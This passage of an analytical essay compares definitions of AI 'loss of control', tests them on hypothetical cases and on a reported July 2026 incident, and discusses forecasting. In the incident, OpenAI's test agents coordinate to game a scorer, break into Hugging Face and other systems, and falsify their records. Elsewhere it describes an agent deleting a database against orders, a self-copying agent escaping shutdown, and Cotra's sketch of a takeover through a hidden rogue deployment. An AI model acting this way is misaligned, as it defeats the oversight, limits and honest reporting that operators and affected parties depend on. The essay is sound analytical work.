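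| An AI hacks financial systems and steals billions | $3 billion | 64 |
| An AI email helper makes Americans more anxious | $6.3 billion a year | 66 |
| AI systems cause months of blackouts in the US and the EU | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| AI-directed weapons draw the US and China into conflict | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| An AI releases a virus that kills 25–35% of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

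Stix and colleagues divide the scale into three bands. A "deviation" falls below $1.4 billion, a score of 62. It causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. "Bounded loss of control" falls above that line and does great damage, but people can eventually contain it. "Strict loss of control", at the top of the scale, is maximally severe and permanent, as extinction would be. Eight of the scenarios are bounded and four are strict. Because none is a deviation, Stix and colleagues infer that the term "loss of control" does not properly apply to events that small.

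The lower threshold comes from a risk assessment that the US Department of Homeland Security led in 2011. To count as a national-level event, an earthquake, a flood or a cyberattack on physical infrastructure had to cause more than $100 million in direct losses, while a cyberattack on data had to cause at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues took the highest figure and adjusted it for inflation to $1.4 billion. If they had used the $100 million figure, the threshold would be a tenth as high. The threshold was also designed for the United States, and $1.4 billion is more than some island states produce in a year.

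The dollar value assigned to a human life matters even more. For the deadliest pandemic, Stix and colleagues use $50,000, following the jurist Richard Posner. At that value, an accident would have to kill 28,000 people for the deaths alone to make it more than a deviation. American regulators commonly use about $10 million. At that value, 140 deaths would be enough, and 55 million would reach the top of the scale, where Stix and colleagues place extinction.

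Different assumptions can move a scenario across a line. The estimate for the email helper assumes that the share of American adults with anxiety disorders rises by one percentage point. If it rose by 0.2 points, the same scenario would count as a deviation. Stix and colleagues drew the upper line for illustration rather than calculating it, because they found no figure in the literature for an existential catastrophe.

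The treatment of persistence is a more serious weakness. The scenarios include little detail on how long the damage would last, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for persistence as for severity. Each scenario's two scores are therefore identical, and the persistence score adds no information.

Stix and colleagues' inference about what the term means is also weak. Writers who imagine the future of AI seldom choose to describe small mishaps in detail, so the absence of such mishaps from the sample is not evidence of how regulators should use the term. Stix and colleagues excluded disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain. Even so, two of their four extinction scenarios come from works about permanent disempowerment, which mention extinction as a likely form of it or route to it.

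Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are inexact and suggest health or wellbeing as alternatives to money. The distinction between severity and persistence is useful even if their way of measuring it is not.

### Three test cases

Three invented cases show how far the definitions diverge.

A shop owner tells an agent to tidy some code and leave the customer database alone. The agent deletes the database. An engineer notices and stops the agent within a minute, then restores the data from a backup.

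In one hypothetical case, an agent copies itself onto rented servers without being asked and pays the rent by doing small translation jobs. It harms no one. The developer wants to shut it down but has no prospect of finding the copies.

In a hypothetical "obedient economy", AI agents set prices, order food, plan deliveries and draft most laws. Each agent does what its owner asks and would stop if told to. But nobody can follow how their combined actions produce the results, and switching them all off would empty the supermarkets within days.

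| | Deleted database | Hidden copies | Obedient economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | No | Yes | The wording fits, but they set passive loss aside |
| Singapore Consensus, both versions | No | Yes, if the agent is "advanced" | Yes |
| European Commission | Only on the broad reading | Yes by the wording, though hardly a systemic risk | Doubtful |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | Yes | No |
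| California's SB 53 | No | No | Only if it causes death or injury |
| RAND | No | Doubtful | Possibly |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Only without a backup | Yes | No |
| Apollo Research's scale | Deviation | Deviation, judged by cost | Outside its scope |

Whether the database deletion counts as loss of control depends on whether disobedience alone is enough. Under the Institute for Security and Technology's definition, it also depends on whether there was a backup, because without one the operator could not have reversed the deletion. This is odd because the agent behaves the same way, and the engineer stops it just as quickly, with or without a backup.

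The hidden copies come closest to what most people would call an agent out of control, but the definitions that require harm have trouble classifying them. Their severity is close to zero and their persistence is extreme, a combination that the scoring formula in Apollo's scale cannot produce. If the developer spent $2 million searching for the copies and there were no other costs, the event would score 43 on both dimensions and count as easy to contain.

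In the obedient economy, the phrase "able to shut down" is ambiguous. People can technically switch everything off, just as a patient can disconnect a ventilator. Bengio and colleagues' phrase "extremely costly" covers this case, but definitions based on disobedience do not. The economy might even make everyone richer, leaving no damage for Apollo's method to measure.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition covers the deleted database but not the obedient economy, while the Singapore Consensus's does the reverse. Neither definition includes every case the other covers, so the probability of loss of control under one sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on its probability under the other.

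### From everyday failure to extinction

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and on the broad reading of the EU Code, people have already lost control of AI many times. The incident with Amazon's agent Kiro is one example. Stix and colleagues describe two more from 2025. A coding tool wiped a company's production database after being told not to change anything, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought a dozen eggs for $31 when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. The egg purchase would score 10 on Apollo's scale.

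Events of this kind are best measured by how often they happen. Suppose an agent disobeys an instruction in one session out of 100,000, and companies run a million sessions a day. About ten such events would occur daily, and the chance of a day without any would be less than one in 20,000. If each one counted as loss of control, estimating the probability of loss of control in the coming year would be pointless, because it would be effectively 1.

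The Institute for Security and Technology separates warning signs from loss of control itself. It lists seven signs, including deception and actions to avoid shutdown, and grades them from level 0, where nobody has observed any, to level 5, where control mechanisms have broken down and corrective measures no longer work. Isolated incidents in commercial use belong to level 2. The institute reports that all seven signs have already appeared in deployed systems, but it still describes loss of control as hypothetical. Under this distinction, an agent that deletes a database can provide evidence about the risk of losing control without counting as a case of it.

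At the other extreme, strict loss of control is almost identical to extinction. All four of Apollo's strict scenarios end with no people left, and Stix and colleagues note that "no clear path to regaining control", read literally, could also describe extinction, since nobody would remain to regain it. An estimate of the probability of strict loss is then little more than an estimate of the probability that AI will kill everyone. It excludes the months of blackouts, and even the virus that kills a quarter of humanity, because people eventually contain both.

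Most of the scenarios fall in the remaining band, bounded loss, where a probability would also be most informative. But the damage they do varies by a factor of 40,000. When two people estimate the probability of bounded loss, even in answer to the same survey question, one could have in mind a $3 billion theft and the other a pandemic that kills two billion people.

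## The definitions tested on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This case tests the definitions better than an invented one because two detailed accounts of it came out on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) alongside a longer technical report. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

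### What the agents did

OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could attack software, so it used a test called ExploitGym. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some of which could run for days. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

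The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks have no solution because the programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some of them found a way to leave messages for one another. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

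Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to get the flag for any task. But after reading about the test online, they concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. Most of their joint effort went into finding a way to fool that check, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions as a motive. By both accounts, the effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting their flags on the first night.

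The attack began early on Saturday 11 July. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended these runs, but don't know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July, still not knowing whose agents they were. Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the runs. OpenAI linked the runs to the Hugging Face breach the next day and disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

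### How far to trust the accounts

The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dates from the last week of that period. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no fee, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting decisions.

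A commenter in the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argues that a report written on these terms should not be called independent. The terms did exclude some important questions, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. But after the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them fuller data, and the published findings are not flattering to the company.

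A bigger worry is how the investigators read the evidence. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These reading agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that the reading agents lied. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, because the investigators could trace messages back to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. The conclusions about motive are less reliable, because they depend on passages of written reasoning that an AI system picked out. OpenAI's own account is the only evidence for events after 13 July, including how OpenAI discovered the agents.

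### Which definitions cover it

The incident prompted another definition from the United Nations. Its General Assembly had set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, in 2025, and the panel devoted its first brief to the breach. A press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. This definition is close to the European Union's, and it does not require the loss of control to be harmful or permanent.

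| Definition | Does the incident count? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | The agents broke their instructions and left the scope of their task |
| UN panel | Arguably, until 19 July | OpenAI did not constrain the agents while it was unaware of them |
| European Commission | On the broad reading | OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents, but it could shut them down |
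| Institute for Security and Technology | Arguably | OpenAI failed to prevent the breach, and nobody can undo the exposure of data |
| RAND | Doubtful | Oversight failed, but the consequences were far from catastrophic |
| Bengio and colleagues | No | People regained control, at a bearable cost |
| Singapore Consensus, both versions | No | There was a clear path to regaining control |
| California's SB 53 | No | The breach injured nobody |
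| Apollo Research's scale | Only as a "deviation" | The damage was too small |

The "arguably" in the table reflects an ambiguity about oversight. The agents got past OpenAI's isolation, but they did not ignore an order to stop, because nobody gave one until 19 July. If control means having a working way to stop the agents, OpenAI had it throughout. On Chin and colleagues' account, which requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, OpenAI lost control when it stopped knowing what its agents were doing. Verma (2026) similarly argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers can't control what they can't see.

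OpenAI had chances to notice what the agents were doing before an alert exposed the attack. An agent left the first improvised message during a training run on 12 May, nearly ten weeks before that alert. In late May an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team wiped the messages while repairing the affected system. The leaders handling the outage did not know that the board existed, and the tests resumed.

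The monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That calculation favours the monitors, because OpenAI had improved them with the incident in mind. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, doubts that such monitoring offers much practical protection, since recognising bad behaviour in one transcript is easier than raising the right alarm across millions.

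The agents did work against one kind of oversight. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of what they had done, and 96 of the transcripts contain falsified entries. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests. In the cases they saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, never about fooling people. This makes the incident a mild case of active loss of control. However, a human reader depends on the same records as a scorer, so the agents' motive would have given that reader little protection.

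#### Harm and recovery

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes a serious intrusion into Hugging Face with limited immediate consequences. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset. On the way, they broke into one other system, belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (OECD, 2026) classes the breach as a disruption of critical infrastructure. This entry comes from an automated incident monitor and does not represent the OECD's official views. The classification seems too broad, since a failure at Hugging Face would inconvenience programmers but leave hospitals and power stations running.

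On Apollo Research's scale, damage of $100 million would score 54, and the incident would have to cost more than $1.4 billion to leave the lowest band. The total might come closer to that threshold if it included OpenAI's pauses in training, which the company says came at "significant cost". But the pauses do not make recovery "extremely costly" in Bengio and colleagues' sense, because OpenAI paused training after it had stopped the agents, to prevent another incident.

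"Deviation" is still an odd label here, because Apollo's lowest band is for events that are easy to contain, and the agents were easy to contain only once people knew about them. The largest drop in activity came on 12 July, before either company had acted against the agents, and its cause is unknown. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that OpenAI was lucky that the breach hit another AI company and not ordinary people.

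The thresholds also affect which incidents companies must disclose. Booth reports that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require disclosure only if an incident risks killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying property worth over $1 billion. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to tell anyone. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, says that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, but that lobbying weakened the final text. In Europe, Küsters thinks the incident probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. So an event can fit the EU's definition of loss of control without anyone having to report it.

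#### Whose control failed

Hugging Face never controlled the agents, but it lost control of some of its own servers for about two days. It regained the servers by shutting out the agents, over which it had no authority. OpenAI had full authority over the agents but did not use it because it did not know they were attacking anyone. Bengio and colleagues' definition concerns control by anyone, so Hugging Face's success in constraining the agents counts. The Institute for Security and Technology's definition concerns control by the operator, which here was OpenAI.

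Other agents took over some of the direction that OpenAI had lost. One coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point taken on work that originated with it. OpenAI describes one agent that paused after reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued. OpenAI suspects that this habit carried over from training that rewarded agents for working together. But some agents read the board, called the attack unethical in their reasoning and declined to take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

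In Chin and colleagues' terms, OpenAI lost the ability to set these agents' goals and failed to notice that the goals had changed. It kept control at other levels, since it could end the runs and afterwards deactivated and encrypted the research model. Humanity as a whole lost control of at most a few servers.

### Misaligned agents or careless companies

On the page introducing its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to loss of control. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and the panel adds that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, says that people could lose control of an agent if it has a misaligned goal, can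 pursue that goal, and works in an environment that lets it do so. In his view, all three conditions were present in July.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reply in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that a company failed to supervise a dangerous test. They accuse the panel of turning corporate misconduct into a technical mystery while neglecting an established remedy, corporate liability. In Booth's article, Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and former OpenAI contractor, makes the related point that the test environment was never truly sealed off. She contrasts it with nuclear plants, which often physically disconnect their systems from the internet.

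OpenAI's findings support both sides. In a test the company built after the incident, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT. This suggests that the environment mattered a great deal. But a better sandbox would not have changed what happened in training. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorized messages had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced the cheating.

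The panel partly agrees with its critics. Its press release describes neglect of basic cybersecurity as the "default interpretation and immediate lesson", but the panel considers the effects of training a graver concern. This ranking affects estimates of the chance of a repeat, because diligent companies could lower the risk within months if careless security was the main cause. If ordinary training produces agents like these, however, stronger containment would leave their propensities unchanged, and later models will be more capable of acting on them.

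Similar cases at other companies make it harder to attribute the incident entirely to OpenAI's carelessness. Days after OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic disclosed a smaller case in which three of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had hacked into three outside organisations during testing (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, Associated Press). Meta reported a similar case in early August. An agent that breaks into an outside party's systems during a test meets the definition in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, whichever company built it. However, the cases do not show that training is to blame, because the companies may share poor testing practices as well as poor training practices. Some observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

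### Whether the agents "went rogue"

Many news reports called the agents rogue. Veiga explains that an AI agent "goes rogue" when it acts beyond the task it was given. The July agents clearly met this definition, but so did the shopping agent that bought expensive eggs. Oliver Buckley, a professor of cyber security, objects in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident* that the system did not go rogue "in the sci-fi sense". He says it treated the internet as one more obstacle between it and its goal.

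Buckley is right that the goal was modest. The agents were trying to get a passing score on a test set by their developer, and they showed no evident hostility toward anyone. But they disobeyed their instructions, which allowed them to exploit only the specified weakness. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized and then continued it.

Safety researchers also use "rogue" in a narrower sense. They define a rogue deployment as a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The July agents do not meet this definition, because OpenAI had launched them in its own tests. However, no human had permitted their joint project, and OpenAI did not discover it for eleven days.

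OpenAI avoids saying that it lost control. In its account, the company calls the incident a "warning shot" that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", and refers to models reaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control". Sam Altman, its chief executive, told Axios (2026) in September that his case for caution rested on the speed of progress and not on this one incident. The observers whom Booth cites called the incident the first real-world instance of a loss-of-control scenario. They and OpenAI do not disagree about the facts of the case, but OpenAI reserves the term for something worse.

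### "More than 50% of the way"

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, published the most alarming reading, speaking for herself, not METR. She wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her starting point was the typical reward hack publicly known six months earlier, in which a single agent edits a test or opens a file of answers. In July, more than a thousand agents cooperated for days on ways to undermine the scoring, and some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others.

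Cotra thinks that one more jump like this in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try hard to maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company. In the path to takeover she sketches from there, the agents recruit newer and more capable models and compromise the systems meant to detect them. The company, suspecting nothing, hands the agents more and more of its work, until they control the company and the development of its future models. If governments and armies depend on those models by then, the agents can seize power.

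Cotra's 50% is her judgment of how far along the path to takeover the incident lies, not the probability that takeover will happen. That probability could be high or low for an incident at the same point on the path. If four steps remain and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the chance of takeover is about 66%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 6%.

Even as a distance, the figure is hard to interpret, because nobody has a unit for measuring how far a reward hack is from a takeover. The agents in July made little effort to hide from people, but agents in a covert deployment would have to hide from them for months. People who disagree with Cotra would dispute whether going from fooling a scorer to hiding for that long is a small step or a very large one. She thinks it could be small, since the agents might have hidden much better if they had been trying to fool human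 investigators. For the same reason, she worries that the next such group of agents may give no clear warning.

At the end of August 2026, Cotra also made the testable forecast that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be capable of establishing a rogue deployment. The forecast is about capability and doesn't cover whether agents will try this or get away with it.

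## What a probability of losing control would refer to

Cotra's forecast about rogue deployments runs to the end of February 2027, but people may still disagree then about whether it came true. If no agent has tried to set up a rogue deployment by that date, it will be hard to show that one could have. Many probabilities of losing control are even vaguer. Such a number means nothing until somebody specifies the event, the AI systems it concerns, the period, the conditions the estimate assumes, and who will judge whether the event happened.

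### Turning a vague question into a precise one

Forecasting websites face this problem because they must eventually declare an answer. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* is a play-money market on incidents in 2026 that cause over $100 million in damage. An AI wrote its rules, according to a note on the page. The period and the threshold are clear, but it is hard to tell whether the July breach would count. The agents did things that OpenAI had not intended, which meets the market's definition of loss of control. But the damage must be "directly attributable" to the AI system, and it is unclear whether that includes the cost of OpenAI's own pauses in training. The rules also exclude systems that were "operating as designed", and a trader could argue that this describes agents whose training had rewarded cheating.

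Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* is more precise about causes, counting only incidents that would not have happened without AI. It values each death at $10 million. It also shows why a probability needs a date, since at one point its traders put the chance at 34% by the end of 2026 and 71% by the end of 2030.

Users of Metaculus, a site that collects and scores forecasts, put the chance of a disastrous AI malfunction at 80%. The question, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A faulty trading program could meet that threshold even if its owner could switch it off at any time, so the 80% is not a probability of losing control.

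A question can also specify severity. Metaculus' *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously*, a draft on the same site, has separate parts for 100 deaths, 1,000 deaths and so on up to a million, all before 2050. A forecaster who answers every part gives a curve of probability against death toll instead of a single number, so readers don't have to guess how severe a disaster the forecaster had in mind.

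Estimates also depend on what people do about the danger. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) gives the example of a large asteroid on course for Earth. Governments would probably try to deflect it, which lowers the probability of an impact, but that low probability wouldn't mean that nobody needs to try. A forecaster can avoid this confusion by estimating the risk if nobody intervenes. The commenter argues that AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems controllable partly to make them useful, and concludes that probabilities are useless here. This conclusion is too strong, because a government choosing between two policies needs the probability under each, and it can describe both policies without imagining a world in which nobody tries to be safe.

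A probability of losing control also depends on who judges whether it happened. On Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027*, forecasters put a 7% chance on anyone confirming that the agents in the July breach took any of OpenAI's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For that to happen, the agents must have taken the weights and somebody must find out and announce it in time. If a theft had only an even chance of being confirmed in time, the 7% would imply a 14% chance that it happened. An organisation with a published scale can also act as judge. In August, for example, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three recent incidents at level 2 of the institute's own scale.

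Suppose someone asks, "How likely are we to lose control of AI?" One precise version, based on the hypothetical agent that copies itself onto rented servers, would be:

> This question assumes that no government bans the training of more capable models before 2032. Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, will any AI agents that nobody deliberately released keep running for 30 days in a row after their developer has tried to shut them down? Three investigators, named in advance, will decide by 30 June 2032. If they cannot tell, the answer is no.

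This question is precise enough that two people who give different answers disagree about the same thing, but it is also narrow. It leaves out the obedient economy, in which every agent would stop if told to. The answer would also be "no" if agents hid so well that their developer never tried to shut them down, which is arguably the worst case. A forecaster who worries about either outcome needs a further question, and no single question covers everything people mean by losing control.

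### Three readings of probability

Even when the question is precise, a probability such as 5% can mean different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes several possible meanings, three of which matter most here.

On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in some group that turn out a certain way. If an agent disobeys an instruction in one session out of 100,000, its probability of disobeying in a session is 1 in 100,000. This reading has trouble with events that happen only once. A fair coin tossed once comes up heads in either all or none of its tosses, so its probability of heads would be 1 or 0. Some frequentists therefore imagine an endless series of repetitions, though nobody can observe one. The mathematician Richard von Mises accepted that single cases have no probability, and wrote that the phrase "probability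 of death" has no meaning when it refers to one person. By his standard, the probability that humanity loses control of AI by 2032 is also meaningless.

A second reading treats probability as a physical tendency. The philosopher Charles Peirce wrote that a die has a "would-be", something like a habit, that shows itself over many throws. Karl Popper wanted to make sense of claims about single events, such as the claim that a particular radium atom has an even chance of decaying within 1,600 years. Philosophers call such a tendency a propensity. They use the word more broadly than AI researchers do, because a whole situation can have a propensity, not just a model. An unprecedented event can have a probability in this sense. A developer can estimate how strongly an agent tends to break out of a certain sandbox by running the same test a thousand times. The world as a whole may also have some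 tendency to lose control of its AI systems, but nobody can rerun the world to measure it. The philosopher Donald Gillies objects that claims about the tendencies of single events are untestable.

The third reading treats a probability as a person's degree of belief, so it applies to any event. Bruno de Finetti defined this degree of belief through betting. If $5 is the price at which someone would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if an event happens, their probability for the event is 5%. Bets on catastrophes are awkward because the winner may have no use for the money. The usual remedy is to ask what price a person would consider fair, whether or not they would actually bet.

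Degrees of belief have to be consistent with one another. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that agents first escape shutdown in 2027, a 5% chance that they first do so in 2028, and an 8% chance that they first do so in either year. A bettor could sell the forecaster two tickets for $5 each, one paying $100 if the first escape happens in 2027 and the other paying $100 if it happens in 2028. The bettor could then buy from the forecaster, for $8, a ticket that pays $100 if it happens in either year. The payouts would cancel out, and the forecaster would lose $2 whatever happened.

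Coherence of this kind is a weak test, because someone who puts the chance of losing control at 0.001% and someone who puts it at 99% can both pass. Nearly all published estimates for severe losses of control are degrees of belief, or calculations that depend on them. Ideally, we would judge whether someone's beliefs deserve attention by comparing their forecasts with what happened.

### Scoring forecasts, and where it fails

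The commonest way of making that comparison is the Brier score. For a forecast *p*, it is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a company will release a model by June and a 20% chance that workers at a chip factory will strike. The company releases the model and nobody strikes. The scores are (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, an average of 0.065. Someone who answered 50% to both questions would average 0.25.

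The Brier score is "proper", which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 30% chance but reports *q*, the expected score is

0.3(1 − *q*)² + 0.7*q*² = (*q* − 0.3)² + 0.21

This is lowest when *q* is 0.3, so exaggerating the risk and playing it down both make the expected score worse.

The Brier score is a poor measure of skill at forecasting rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and it does not happen. Their estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, but their scores differ by only 0.0001. On an ordinary question whose answer turns out to be yes, raising a forecast from 60% to 61% improves the score by 0.0079, 79 times as much. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record and still be wrong about small risks by orders of magnitude.

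Forecasting tournaments have mostly avoided such questions. The organisers of the American intelligence tournaments that identified "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, chose questions about events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) defend this research against the statistician Nassim Taleb and his colleagues in *False Dichotomy Alert*. But they concede that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit of such methods to fall toward zero as events get rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly it falls.

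They suggest a harsher rule, the logarithmic score, for extreme events. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it probability *p* receives a penalty of −ln(*p*). The penalty is 4.6 for a forecast of 1%, 13.8 for one in a million, and infinite for zero. This rule penalizes people who underestimated a risk that came about, but barely penalizes those who overestimate risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the difficulty with two imaginary forecasters. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G does the same, but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F is the better forecaster, but each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95% sure that F would get the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. Their forecasts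 differ on only 1% of questions, and only slightly on those, so luck on the other questions hides the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

That conclusion depends heavily on F and G answering separate questions. If they answer the same ones, luck affects their scores equally wherever their forecasts agree, and the Brier score can distinguish them with only about 80,000 questions. Only the 800 or so questions with a true probability below 1% affect the comparison, so a tournament made up entirely of rare events could distinguish G from F with hundreds of questions. It would still not show whether skill at forecasting events such as dam failures and bank collapses carries over to AI.

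Forecasts about the distant future are also hard to score, because a forecaster who predicts something about 2100 will probably not be alive when the answer is known. Scoring doesn't work at all for questions about extinction. Forecasts can be scored only if extinction doesn't happen, so a forecast of 0% always scores best, however high the risk was.

Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait for an outcome by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers. In tests, such as one on the effects of Covid-19 policies, its forecasts were as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would work for extinction, because forecasters have so little evidence to draw on and can copy the published median of an earlier tournament. If forecasters share a mistake, the method would also reward them for repeating it.

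### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

These problems with scoring form one part of a broader argument against using probabilities of extinction from AI in public policy. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, or to companies using them. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could not reject.
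2. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: with the frequency of similar events, with a reliable model of how the event would come about, or with a record of good judgment.
3. Nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI closely enough to supply a frequency.
4. Nobody has a tested theory from which to calculate the probability.
5. No forecaster has a record that demonstrates skill at questions like this one.
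6. So no existing estimate can justify restricting the development of AI.

Car insurance illustrates what the third step requires. Insurers have records of many accidents by similar drivers, and choosing a somewhat different group of drivers might change their estimates by 20%.

The fourth step draws on a story in which Sherlock Holmes gives a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect. He can be this exact because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Asteroid impacts are the nearest real case. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any they have seen, because they have observed thousands of small ones and physics relates an asteroid's size to how often one like it hits the Earth. For AI, the unknowns include future inventions and how governments will respond to them.

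Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about extinction is strong, but its premises are weaker for lesser losses of control. AI agents at several companies broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, so there is now the start of a record of such incidents. A developer that runs the same test a thousand times can also measure how often a failure occurs in that test. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasting milestones such as economic effects, where forecasters can build up a track record.

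It is difficult to extrapolate from small events to large ones. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably yield a tiny probability of extinction, but it would describe today's systems, not the future ones that people worry about. Astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroids to large ones because both obey the same physics. Nobody has shown that a loss of control a thousand times as bad as the July breach would come about in the same way.

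The first step is a debatable political principle. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that restrictions need stronger reasons when they rest on anticipated harm and burden companies that are not directly responsible for it. But those arguments are about misuse by others. If a company's own agents might escape, the company is responsible, and the people it puts at risk could also demand a justification. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues more generally against classifying risks as "speculative" and then giving them low priority.

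One commenter on the 2024 essay also noticed that uncertainty affects the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" existential risk, which is a claim about the same probability they consider impossible to estimate. In a footnote, they set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, mainly because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That might settle who has to produce evidence first, but it doesn't support their claim that restrictions would increase the risk.

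### How the choice of comparison changes the estimate

Even ordinary events belong to more than one reference class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who wants to know his chance of living to 80. He is a male, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and each group has its own survival rate. For AI, people disagree about what kind of thing they are comparing.

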